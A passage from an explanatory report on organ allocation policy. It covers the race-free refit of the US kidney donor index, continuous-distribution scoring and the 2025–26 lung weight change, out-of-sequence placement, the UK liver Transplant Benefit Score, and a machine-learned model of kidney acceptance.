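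Despite this objection, removing race without adding a genetic test might not make the score more accurate, because it would underestimate the eighth donor's risk by even more than before. The case for removing race therefore also depends on accepting some loss of accuracy to avoid giving every Black donor's kidneys a worse score. The loss was probably small, because the KDPI was never very accurate.

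On 31 October 2024 the OPTN removed race and hepatitis C from the KDPI. The hepatitis C term was outdated because the original model used transplants from 1995 to 2005, before new drugs made the disease curable. Infected donors' kidneys now do about as well as others. The analysts refitted the model with the remaining eight factors, using transplants from 2018 to 2021.

The scores changed at once. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Booker, 2025) compared the six months before and after the change. The median KDPI for Black donors fell from 69 to 58 per cent, and their share of donors in the best 20 per cent rose from 6.1 to 17.1 per cent. Because the KDPI is a ranking, other donors' scores got worse. The new formula put 11.1 per cent of all donors in a better group than the old one would have, and 11.7 per cent in a worse group. Nonuse of Black donors'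 kidneys fell from 31.5 to 29.0 per cent, while overall nonuse hardly changed.

He and colleagues, one of whom sits on the OPTN's board, compared the full years before and after the change. The table gives the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted.

| KDPI | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
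| 21–34% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Use of Black donors' kidneys rose by 4.6 percentage points overall but fell within every KDPI group. Both could happen because many of these kidneys moved into better groups, where hospitals accept more kidneys, but were less attractive to hospitals than the kidneys already there. Researchers suggest that some hospitals may still be rating Black donors' kidneys lower out of habit.

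Before the change, hospitals used more kidneys from Black donors than from others in every KDPI group, as if they knew the score exaggerated the risk and adjusted for it. Afterwards, they used fewer in three of the four groups. One explanation is that hospitals had always given a donor's race some weight, but less than the old formula did. Differences in the kidneys themselves could also produce this pattern.

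If hospitals had considered only the KDPI group and kept accepting Black donors' kidneys at the old rate for each group, the move into better groups would have raised overall use of those kidneys to about 76 per cent. If hospitals had ignored the score, use would probably have risen by 2 points, as it did for other donors, to about 69 per cent. Actual use was 71.5 per cent, which is closer to the second figure. The gain of 2.6 points beyond the rise for other donors amounts to about 100 more transplants in the year, and other changes to allocation during that period may have contributed to it.

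## Setting the weights of a single composite score, 2018 to 2026

The circles introduced in 2021 moved the hard boundaries in kidney allocation but did not remove them. The OPTN's board had decided in 2018 to replace such boundaries for every organ with *continuous distribution*, which gives each candidate a single score and ranks them by it. Lung allocation changed over in March 2023. Kidney allocation has not, because HRSA halted the work in July 2025. By then, procurement organisations were bypassing the official ranking for about one organ in five.

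### One score in place of categories

Critics object to categories because a single fact about a patient can override all the others. In the earlier example, no amount of waiting could have put Walter ahead of Ines for the best kidneys, because she was in the top EPTS group. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) gives one of the project's goals as removing "hard boundaries" that keep candidates from moving up the match run. In a single score, Ines's longer expected survival would earn her a limited number of points, which Walter's waiting time could eventually outweigh.

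The composite score is a weighted sum, like the scores in the earlier points systems. But a *rating scale* now converts each fact about the candidate into a number between 0 and 1, so a criterion's weight is the most points a candidate can earn from it. The weights add up to 100, so a reader can see how much of the total each criterion could contribute. This was not possible with the old tables, which had no maximum for waiting time and gave no points for belonging to a category.

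The kidney committee's scale for distance turns a boundary into a gradual decline. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a scale on which candidates within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital get full points, and the rating falls to 85 per cent at 250 miles, 25 per cent at 500 and zero at 5,181. If distance had a weight of 10, a candidate at 240 miles would earn 8.6 points and one at 260 miles 8.3. A slightly longer wait could make up the difference. The committee kept the 250 and 500 miles from the circles as the points where the slope changes.

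Weights can also depend on the kidney. For kidneys with a KDPI above 85 per cent, the committee considered giving distance more weight, which in simulations reduced how far the kidneys travelled. It also considered removing the priority for children and past living donors for these kidneys, because these candidates would rarely accept them.

A sum of limited weights cannot guarantee anyone absolute priority, so a patient about to lose access to dialysis might rank below someone with moderately high ratings on several other criteria. The committee could prevent this with a very large weight, but that would in effect create a separate priority category. Small differences in score would also decide who came first, and a participant in one of the OPTN's regional meetings asked whether those differences were meaningful enough to justify that. Another participant thought the system closely resembled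 LYFT. Expected survival would have much less influence than it had in the 2008 formula, but the old complaint about unpredictable rankings would still apply, since each candidate's score would change with every donor.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

To find the first set of weights, the kidney committee ran a public exercise in the autumn of 2021. Participants compared the criteria in pairs and judged which mattered more. The committee also held focus groups with patients and procurement organisations.

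A standard way to convert such judgements into weights is the *analytic hierarchy process*, which asks how many times more important one criterion is than another. Suppose Maria thinks waiting time is twice as important as sensitisation, sensitisation is three times as important as distance, and waiting time is four times as important as distance. Her answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that waiting time is six times as important as distance. The method handles this by taking the geometric mean of each criterion's ratios to all three, including itself:

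- Waiting time: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- Sensitisation: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- Distance: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives weights of 56, 32 and 12 per cent. Waiting time is then 4.6 times as important as distance, between the 4 that Maria stated and the 6 that her other answers implied. Analysts can then combine the weights of many participants. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair takes some time.

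"More important" has no definite meaning until people know what range each criterion covers. The weight on distance is the value of being within 50 miles of the donor instead of 5,181 miles away. Someone who imagines a kidney travelling from Boston to New York will probably consider distance unimportant, while someone who imagines it going to Hawaii may not. They could give different answers even if they agree about how far a kidney should travel.

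Participants also could not tell from the comparisons what effect their weights would have. A person might want sensitised patients to have a better chance of a transplant without knowing whether that takes a weight of 10 or 30. The committee used the responses to set its initial weights, and SRTR received them for simulation in spring 2022. After seeing the results, the committee began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to search for weights in a different way.

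### Choosing results and calculating the weights

The other way is to specify the results and calculate weights that would produce them. The UNOS board tried this in 1989, when it asked how many extra points would get young children a transplant within a year. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis developed a general method in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013).

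Their method first uses a set of past donors and candidates to calculate which assignment of kidneys would add the most years of life while meeting certain conditions. One condition might be that patients over 50 receive at least half the kidneys. The calculation also gives the years of life that society would gain by relaxing each condition slightly. Suppose the last kidney reserved for an older patient adds four years of life but would have added seven for a younger one. The difference is three years, so the method credits every older patient with three extra years. With these adjustments, the ranking no longer needs a separate quota.

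This ideal assignment relies on information about all the kidneys that will arrive, which isn't available in a real match run. The last step therefore uses regression to produce an ordinary points system, with weights on permitted criteria, such as waiting time and sensitisation, that bring scores as close as possible to the adjusted values.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their method against the 2008 formula. With the same criteria and fairness conditions, their weights increased the life years gained by about 8 per cent. This suggests that the round numbers the OPTN's committee had chosen by hand gave up some years of life without making the formula any fairer. But the conditions protected only the groups they named, so a patient outside those groups could lose priority even when every condition was met.

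Speed was another obstacle, because simulating a year of allocation took more than six hours. Pivo and colleagues (2025) cut this to about 15 seconds, which reduced the time needed to test a thousand policies one after another from more than 250 days to a little over four hours. They searched thousands of policies.

The committee could now ask for outcomes directly. Temple lists what it wanted from the ten criteria:

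| Criterion | Desired result |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | High priority, similar to the existing rules |
| HLA-DR matching | Similar priority to the existing rules; as few failed transplants as possible |
| Expected survival and kidney quality | Long-lasting kidneys for candidates with long expected survival; no change in the top group's transplant rate; equal access for everyone else |
| Blood type | No loss of access, especially for groups O and B |
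| Sensitisation | Equal access at all levels of CPRA; the greatest possible access at 99.9 per cent and above |
| Past living donors | High priority, similar to children's |
| Children | High priority, similar to past donors' |
| Kidney failure after a liver, heart or lung transplant | Similar priority to the existing rules |
| Waiting time | Recipients who have waited as long as possible |
| Distance | Short journeys, especially for high-KDPI kidneys, but more flexibility for children and highly sensitised patients |

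Under seven of the ten entries, the new score would preserve something about the old rules. This was deliberate, because the project originally aimed to change the form of the system with minimal disruption. As a result, much of the moral content of the new weights would have come from decisions made before 2014, including some that were compromises or guesses at the time.

The goals also conflict. A rare compatible kidney for a highly sensitised patient may be a thousand miles away, so improving that patient's access means that kidneys travel farther. A search can discard any policy that does worse than another on every goal, but many remain that do better on some goals and worse on others. MIT's analysis showed the committee how giving a criterion more priority would change the outcomes. The members then had to decide how many extra miles, or how much less waiting-time priority, to accept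 for each gain in access. They were still choosing exchange rates between goals, but they could do so by comparing results they understood.

### More goals and an imperfect simulator

In September 2023 the OPTN's board also told the kidney committee to reduce nonuse, reduce out-of-sequence allocation and consider a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. The existing simulator could not estimate nonuse, so SRTR tried nine combinations of models of how hospitals accept kidneys. The best combination reproduced past trends across different groups of kidneys but slightly underestimated nonuse. None could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend in cold storage, and long storage is one of the main ways a slow ranking causes waste.

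Any search depends on the accuracy of its simulator, and the 2014 forecasts were off by 7 percentage points on the rise in transplants for the most sensitised patients. Searching thousands of policies can make such errors worse, because the search tends to select policies whose benefits the simulator exaggerates. Testing the selected policies with a different simulator helps only if that simulator does not have the same errors.

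The committee also discussed changes to the score itself. One would reverse the usual credit for waiting when a kidney was hard to place, so that newer candidates came first. Another would give points for the likelihood that a hospital would accept the offer. Both might keep kidneys from going unused, because hospitals often refuse lower-quality ones for patients near the top of the list. But the second would make a patient's rank depend on the hospital staff's past decisions, which the patient cannot control.

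### The lung score

Lung allocation has used a composite score since March 2023, so it is the best evidence of how these choices work in practice. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after an emergency change that took effect in May 2026.

| Goal | What earns points | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | A high risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
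| Post-transplant outcomes | Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology | Blood type, sensitisation or height that rules out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (originally 20 points) or a past living donor (5) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Medical urgency and expected survival after a transplant started with equal weight. The score also counts height because short people need small lungs. Early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026).

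But patients with blood group O did much worse than the simulations had predicted. They can receive lungs only from group O donors, while group O lungs can go to patients of any group. The old rules protected them by giving priority to candidates with the same blood group as the donor. The new score replaced that priority with points for blood type. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, wrote in a public comment on the policy that transplants for group O patients fell significantly soon after the change, because the simulations had underestimated the importance of the lost priority. In September 2023 the OPTN rescaled the points for group O to 5, and these patients' transplant rate improved.

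The problem remained in October 2025, when the lung committee met to discuss concerns about group O patients' access (OPTN, 2025). Still, the OPTN had recognised a serious mistake and changed the score in about six months. Redrawing categories would probably have taken longer. One of the project's stated goals was to make future changes faster, and the ease of adjusting the score later became an argument for the emergency change.

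### Bypassing the ranking

A formula matters only if the people placing organs follow it. In *out-of-sequence allocation*, a procurement organisation gives an organ to someone other than the next candidate on the match run. In Pittsburgh in 1986, surgeons departed from the ranking for six of 253 kidneys and explained each exception. According to the OPTN (2025), a HRSA representative told the lung committee that one organ in five had been allocated out of sequence in 2024. The share for lungs was about 15 per cent. In comments on the kidney project, a member of one OPTN region described a dramatic rise in out-of-sequence allocation since the introduction of the circles.

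Procurement organisations say they do this mainly to save time. A member of the lung committee explained that getting through 20 candidates would take 11 hours if everyone used all the available time. Each hospital has an hour to answer the first notification, then 30 minutes for each patient when that patient's turn comes, even if several are at the same hospital. The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations argued that wider sharing had made kidney allocation fairer but had led to the loss of transplantable kidneys. The University of Arkansas wanted organisations to remain free to "skip the list" and go straight to hospitals known to accept difficult organs. It feared that time-consuming paperwork would harm patients and waste kidneys.

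This argument is strong when many hospitals have already refused a kidney and one more refusal may waste it. It is weaker when the organisation skips people near the start of the list. The lung committee's chair told the board that out-of-sequence placement often happened early in the match run, according to another summary from the OPTN (2025). The vice chair suggested that staff who face a long and complicated list may decide in advance not to work through it. That saves effort, but it doesn't show that the organ would otherwise have gone to waste.

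The patients passed over are, by definition, those the formula ranked highest. HRSA estimated that the practice had affected about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list. Many of them would not have received the organ anyway. One surgeon in Los Angeles described having to decline each kidney offered to patients at the top of the list from places as far away as Minnesota, after every hospital near the donor had refused it. A member of the lung committee asked for evidence on whether being skipped made a patient more likely to die or leave the list. Without that evidence, the 90 per cent figure can't be used to judge how much harm the practice does.

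The OPTN's pancreas committee said that organisations often place difficult kidneys according to their relationships with particular hospitals, not distance. A patient at a hospital without such a relationship may never hear about the kidney. Some organisations make an "open offer" to a hospital, which then chooses the recipient. This gives doctors back much of the discretion that the points system took from them in 1987. In a letter to the OPTN's president, HRSA (2025) emphasised that federal rules require offers to go to individual patients in ranked order.

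In 2025 HRSA directed the OPTN to correct the problem. The work included defining what counts as an offer, finding ways to improve compliance and designing a lawful way to place difficult kidneys quickly. HRSA also began producing compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations.

### The emergency change to the lung score

In an October 2025 letter, HRSA reported that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had risen after continuous distribution began. The new score ranked candidates from many hospitals together, and the number of hospitals in each match run had risen by 50 per cent. HRSA also cited a study that found 59 per cent more lung offers after the change. The OPTN's board gave the lung committee a few weeks to propose a remedy.

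The simplest remedy was to give more points to candidates near the donor, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear early in the ranking. On 17 November the committee compared three new rating scales for distance. The first two made points fall more steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, the first to 50 per cent of the maximum and the second to 25 per cent. The third also reduced points to 25 per cent but gave full points to all candidates within 100 miles.

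| Scale | Weight on placement efficiency | Typical number of hospitals among the first 25 places (previously 16) | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| 2 | 15% | 14 | Slight increase, within the margin of error |
| 3 | 10% | 15 | Upward trend |

All three shortened the typical journey by about 100 miles. The second had the smallest effect on children. Short candidates, who already had the most trouble getting lungs, might lose a little more access under any of the three. An SRTR representative pointed out that these disadvantages add up. Many short candidates are women, and a short woman with blood group O faces two barriers.

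All 12 members who voted wanted to leave the score unchanged and monitor the situation. Out-of-sequence placement had been falling for two months without a rule change, and one member suggested that greater attention to the problem might have changed organisations' behaviour. Several members wanted another three to six months of data. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second scale with a weight of 15 per cent, and three abstained.

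HRSA's representatives argued for acting immediately. They said compliance had fallen more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation a great deal, than in the West, where it had changed little. They also said that the OPTN faced legal liability, that money that could have helped patients was going to lawyers, and that allocation should be orderly, not arbitrary. They added that continuous distribution existed partly to make such adjustments easy, and that about two months of data would show whether this one worked.

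The regional pattern is reasonable evidence that the score contributed to the problem, since a nationwide decline in discipline would not explain it. But the recent improvement suggests that oversight could reduce out-of-sequence placement without reducing anyone's points. Two months was also too short to check for the most serious harm. The SRTR representative warned that deaths on the waiting list are so rare that a real increase could go unnoticed, and that some patients might survive the longer wait but be much sicker when they reach surgery.

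The OPTN (2025) reports that the board voted 30 to 2 for the committee's fallback option on 20 November. The board heard that out-of-sequence placement of lungs was already approaching the level it had before continuous distribution, and that weights above 15 per cent were associated with more deaths. Members discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching closely. They used an emergency procedure, which allowed the change to take effect before public comment.

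### What five points changed

To give distance five more points, the board multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The ratios among those other weights stayed the same, so urgency and survival after a transplant still counted equally, but distance now counted for more relative to each of them.

Suppose Grace is listed near the donor and gets 90 per cent of the points for placement efficiency, while Leo is far away and gets 50 per cent. Under the old weights, this gave Grace a lead of 4 points. Urgency was worth up to 25 points, so Leo could catch up if his urgency rating was 16 percentage points higher than hers. Under the new weights, her lead is 6 points and urgency is worth up to 23.6, so he needs a rating about 25 percentage points higher. In general, offsetting the same advantage in the distance rating now takes an urgency advantage 59 per cent larger than before. The new rating scale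 could widen the gap further, because it is steeper for candidates between 400 and 1,000 miles away.

Reducing everything in proportion was one choice among many, and it affected some patients more than others. A group O patient lost up to 0.28 points relative to someone with no points for blood type, and a child lost 1.1 points relative to an adult. Sinha objected to weakening the protection for group O soon after the OPTN had found it too weak. He preferred to restore the original weights, but failing that, he proposed taking all five points from the 20 for children, who he thought would still rank ahead of any adult. The weights alone do not guarantee this, because an adult can earn more than 15 points for urgency, but his proposal shows that the board could have left the other criteria unchanged by taking all the points from one group.

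Two other doctors, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, questioned whether distance needed more weight, since hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. They feared that the change would harm older patients with scarring of the lungs, who can deteriorate quickly and already lose points for their shorter expected survival after a transplant.

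Patient groups objected to the change and to how the board made it. In a February 2026 letter supported by 17 other organisations, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the board had overridden the committee's unanimous advice and had not explained when the change would happen or when the public could comment. It also argued that the problem had largely resolved itself. On its campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the foundation accused officials of replacing careful modelling with a "fix it later" approach. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also sent objections.

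The charge about the committee is correct about its first vote, though the board did adopt the option that most members considered least harmful. The complaint about the emergency procedure is harder to answer, because the new weights took effect only in May 2026, almost six months after the vote. That would have been long enough for a public consultation and most of the monitoring the committee had requested.

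HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited comments until 3 July. Under the board's resolution, the temporary weights expire in May 2027, a year after taking effect, unless the board adopts or replaces them. As of late November 2026, the OPTN news listed by HRSA included no decision on the lung score, so the weights appear to remain in force.

### The pause and the draft protocol for kidneys

HRSA had paused the kidney project before the dispute over lungs. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (July 2025) announced that the OPTN would pause all new policy work on continuous distribution. HRSA said the OPTN should first deal with out-of-sequence allocation, which affected every type of organ, and learn from the problems with existing policies.

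Before the pause, some members of the OPTN's regions wanted a procedure for hard-to-place kidneys first, and others warned that wider sharing had already made allocation too slow. But Emma Roberts, a patient waiting for a transplant, argued in March 2025 that the OPTN should design the new score to address out-of-sequence placement instead of repairing the current system and then replacing it. The experience with lungs supports some caution, since continuous distribution produces longer rankings, which can give organisations more reason to bypass them. However, the pause also keeps the boundaries that the project was meant to remove.

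Work continued separately on a procedure for kidneys at risk of nonuse. The kidney committee's draft would have created a national fast route for these kidneys, identifying them by fixed criteria rather than with a model that predicts refusals. For example, a kidney would qualify if it had been in cold storage for more than six hours when a hospital accepted it. The draft would also have let hospitals specify which patients could receive such offers. Offers would have gone out in batches, with each kidney going to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted.

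In its letter of 30 July 2025, HRSA objected that nobody could reliably check the six-hour rule. The computer system overwrote the times of offers, so an organisation could exaggerate how long a kidney had been in storage and then use the fast route. Members of the OPTN's data committee had raised the same problem, and also thought the criteria would include many kidneys that did not need special treatment. One member of the kidney committee asked what would stop hospitals from marking every patient as eligible, which would make the fast route as crowded as the ordinary list.

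Members of the data committee also objected that reducing nonuse was not a sufficient goal, because a transplant that fails soon afterwards may not help the patient. They wanted evidence on which patients benefit from these kidneys. HRSA agreed, and suggested testing batch offers on a range of organs, ideally in a randomised trial. A trial would provide better evidence than another simulation, because the outcome depends on how surgeons and coordinators respond. HRSA accepted that the draft could replace open offers to hospitals with offers to individual patients, but feared that without reliable records the policy would provide an official way to continue skipping the list.

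HRSA asked for answers by the end of September. A workgroup took over the draft and had delivered a new version by January 2026. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reported that month that HRSA's lawyers and the OPTN's board were reviewing it before public comment. In March the board expected recommendations and a timetable in April, according to the OPTN (2026). HRSA's November news list does not mention the adoption of the protocol or an end to the pause, so kidney allocation in December 2026 apparently still uses the 2014 categories and the 2021 circles.

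HRSA is seeking stronger powers over organisations that ignore the ranking. Its *July 2026 update* (2026) describes a planned regulation that would let the health secretary directly enforce certain critical OPTN policies for the first time.

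## Learned predictions inside allocation rules

The kidney committee's draft fast route used fixed criteria to identify kidneys at risk of nonuse. A learned model could instead estimate that risk from records of which kidneys hospitals accepted, and researchers have tested one on US data. The United Kingdom already uses learned predictions to allocate livers. Since 2018 it has ranked most adults on its waiting list by how much longer statistical models predict they would live with a transplant than without one.

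### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

Under the previous system, livers went to transplant centres according to where the donor was, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In November 2013 a working group began looking for an alternative. It wanted the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), defines the Transplant Benefit Score as:

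score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Like LYFT for kidneys, the UK liver score subtracts a patient's expected survival without a transplant from their expected survival with one, but it counts only the first five years. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, blood test results and the size and number of any tumours, and six about the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes. The computer recalculates the scores for each donated liver and offers the liver to the compatible patient with the highest score.

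Some patients are not ranked by this score. Super-urgent patients come first, in order of registration. Patients with *variant syndromes*, for whom the usual measure of severity is often irrelevant, have a separate list. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer chooses between the two lists at random, with a 10 per cent chance of choosing the variant-syndrome list, on which it ranks patients by waiting time. The health service had no common measure of benefit for the two groups, so it used a quota that reflects the variant-syndrome patients' share of new registrations.

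NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper, describes how analysts built the predictions. They fitted Cox models, also used for EPTS, to 4,827 waiting-list registrations and 3,484 transplants from 2006 to 2012. Doctors had usually transplanted the sickest patients first, so the waiting-list records didn't show how long those patients would have lived without a new liver. The analysts compensated by giving more weight to similar patients who were still waiting, which made the estimates less precise.

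Few patients stayed on the list for more than two years, so the records also contained little information about the third to fifth years without a transplant. When the analysts updated the models, they filled this gap with survival curves that they estimated from other registries and existing clinical knowledge, so the learned prediction depended partly on expert judgement.

### Five years instead of a lifetime

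Suppose that Nadia, who is 30, and Frank, who is 62, could both receive the same liver. The predictions in the table are invented.

| | Nadia | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without a transplant, out of the next five | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Expected years with a transplant, out of the next five | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Expected gain over a lifetime | 29 | 11 |

Frank gets the liver, although Nadia would gain far more years from it. The calculation counts only the first five years, and almost all of her extra gain comes later.

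A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. A *Financial Times* investigation made the problem widely known in November 2023, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned of the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She eventually found a web app, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculated scores and showed her how much her age counted against her. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

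The developers said they chose five years because data for that period "were readily available", while longer follow-up was not. That is a reasonable constraint on a statistical study but a poor reason to give no value to the sixth year of a patient's life. The justification was also weaker for the waiting-list records, which were sparse after only two years.

The five-year limit also reduced the influence of predicted survival after a transplant. About 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so the models predicted that patients in most groups would live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Scores therefore differed mainly because of predicted survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly ranks patients by need, although its designers had justified it on the grounds that it also considered survival after a transplant.

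A ranking by need is defensible, because many people would want Frank to go first if he really is more likely to die soon. After 2018, livers shifted from younger to older patients, but waiting-list death rates also became more equal across ages, and short-term deaths on the list fell. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved lives, though they suspect that the simultaneous move to national sharing explains some of the improvement. The evidence supports the scheme as a way to prevent early deaths, but does not show that livers go to the patients who would gain the most years.

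### Why cancer patients rarely came first

The waiting-list model also predicted that, without a transplant, a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient who did not have cancer. In the first three years of the scheme, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) argues that patients and doctors need to understand how such algorithms reach their results.

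Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each model could look reasonable by itself because neither contained a coefficient that compared the two groups. The mistake appeared only when someone changed a patient's diagnosis and recalculated the score.

The health service's methods paper suggests that the effect could be large. Each model started with a *baseline*, a survival curve for an average patient, and adjusted it for the other factors. The analysts had given all new patients the baseline for the earliest year in the data, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. They later found that the curve varied greatly with the year they chose. Because the two groups had separate baselines, this apparently technical choice could move every cancer patient up or down relative to everyone else.

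Transplant doctors defended the scheme. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) responded in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that their cancer may return after an early transplant. They also emphasised that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

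*Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) partly supports each side. It found that patients with liver cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it, which contradicts the UK model's prediction. But patients with cancer tend to have better liver function, and most of them gain less from a transplant. So giving cancer patients lower priority on average could be correct even though the model was wrong about the effect of cancer itself.

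To repair the score, a working group compared 14 simulations that used different data, baselines and variables. Besides deaths and total life years, the group examined how often a cancer patient came first for a liver. It was therefore partly judging the predictions by how they would distribute livers. That was a sensible check on an implausible result, but how often cancer patients should come first is a policy choice that survival data cannot settle.

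The health service introduced new estimates on 4 October 2022, according to a monitoring report from NHS Blood and Transplant. The revision addressed the problem for cancer patients but kept the five-year limit.

### The review of the liver scheme

A broader review followed in 2025. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked patients to contribute. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a joint response from a group of charities, requested peer review of the calculation and reconsideration of the weight it gives to age. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood.

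*NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to the draft review, describes several of the review's recommendations. The review recommended that the new scheme be simpler, not use age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life in its measure of need, allow appeals and provide a tool for calculating scores. It also reported that some agreed changes had still not been implemented after more than five years.

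The review committee had finished its work by December 2025. Manas, the health service's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 critique with Attia.

### Whether more complex models would predict better

Existing records may leave little room to predict survival after a kidney transplant more accurately, since adding every available predictor barely improved the accuracy of the EPTS score. That test used conventional regression. Machine learning might do somewhat better because it can find combinations of factors that a regression misses, but it cannot use information that was never recorded.

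Survival after a transplant is hard to predict for other organs too. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US allocation scores, reports that the former lung score had a concordance of 0.85 for survival on the waiting list but only 0.58 for survival after a transplant, not much better than chance. The second figure was low probably in part because the formula left out facts about the donor.

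The same review describes a machine-learned liver score that Bertsimas and colleagues developed in 2018. In simulations, it reduced deaths in every group they examined compared with the existing score. The US nevertheless adopted a simpler formula, MELD 3.0, because it was easier to verify and understand. No one outside the original team had validated the machine-learned score.

Small changes in a score's overall accuracy can still matter to particular groups. Concordance averages over all pairs of patients, so a large error that affects one group may barely change it. MELD 3.0 raised concordance only from 0.862 to 0.869, but it gave women extra points to correct a disadvantage in the old score, and researchers estimated that it would prevent at least 20 deaths a year. Removing race from the original donor risk score lowered its concordance only from 0.640 to 0.639.

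### Predicting which kidneys hospitals will accept

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) predict hospitals' behaviour instead of patients' survival. Their system is meant to help procurement organisations decide when to stop following the match run and place a kidney out of sequence. It estimates whether a hospital will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 candidates. They shorten this to "acceptance within 100 offers", though hospitals' automatic filters remove some candidates before anyone considers them.

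The records covered 143,821 kidneys from 71,913 donors in 2016–2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. Pollack and colleagues excluded the pandemic years and donors with recorded out-of-sequence placements. They used 70 per cent of the donors to train the models, 15 per cent to measure uncertainty and the rest for a final test. Hospitals had accepted 65.5 per cent of the 21,574 test kidneys within 100 offers.

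The cut-off of 100 has some support in the data. About 90 per cent of the kidneys that hospitals eventually accepted had a recipient by that point. Hospitals ultimately discarded 58 per cent of the kidneys still unplaced at that point, compared with 20 per cent of all kidneys at the start of the match run.

The most accurate model was XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. Among test kidneys with a KDPI below 85 per cent, it correctly flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that hospitals did not accept early and wrongly flagged 1,870 of the 13,612 that they did accept early. A rule based on KDPI alone correctly flagged 485 fewer and wrongly flagged 1,111 more, so learning from the full donor record clearly improved the prediction.

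### The price of a needless diversion

A prediction does not determine what to do with a kidney. Let *p* be the probability that a hospital accepts it within 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney on the match run if no hospital accepts it early, and a cost of β to diverting one that a hospital would have accepted early. The expected costs are:

- keep the kidney on the match run: 1 − *p*
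- divert it: β*p*

Diverting has the lower expected penalty when β*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, so the system recommends diverting any kidney with less than a two-thirds chance of early acceptance. It would recommend diverting a kidney with a 60 per cent chance, because the expected penalty is 0.3 for diverting it and 0.4 for keeping it. If β were 1, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent and the same kidney would stay in the match run.

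Nobody can determine the right β from records of past offers, because β sets the trade-off between the risk of wasting a kidney and the unfairness of bypassing the patient at the front of the queue. Pollack and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 9, which moved the threshold from 91 per cent down to 10 per cent.

They describe β = 0.5 as treating a kidney saved from discard as twice as important as keeping to the match run. But the cost of 1 applies to every kidney that hospitals do not accept early. Hospitals later accepted about one in five of those kidneys, and others might have been discarded even after a diversion. If diversion saved one in four of the hard-to-place kidneys, β = 0.5 would imply that one saved kidney was worth eight needless diversions, not two. People asked to choose β would need an estimate of that success rate to know how many needless diversions they were accepting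 for each kidney saved.

### How the readable rules performed

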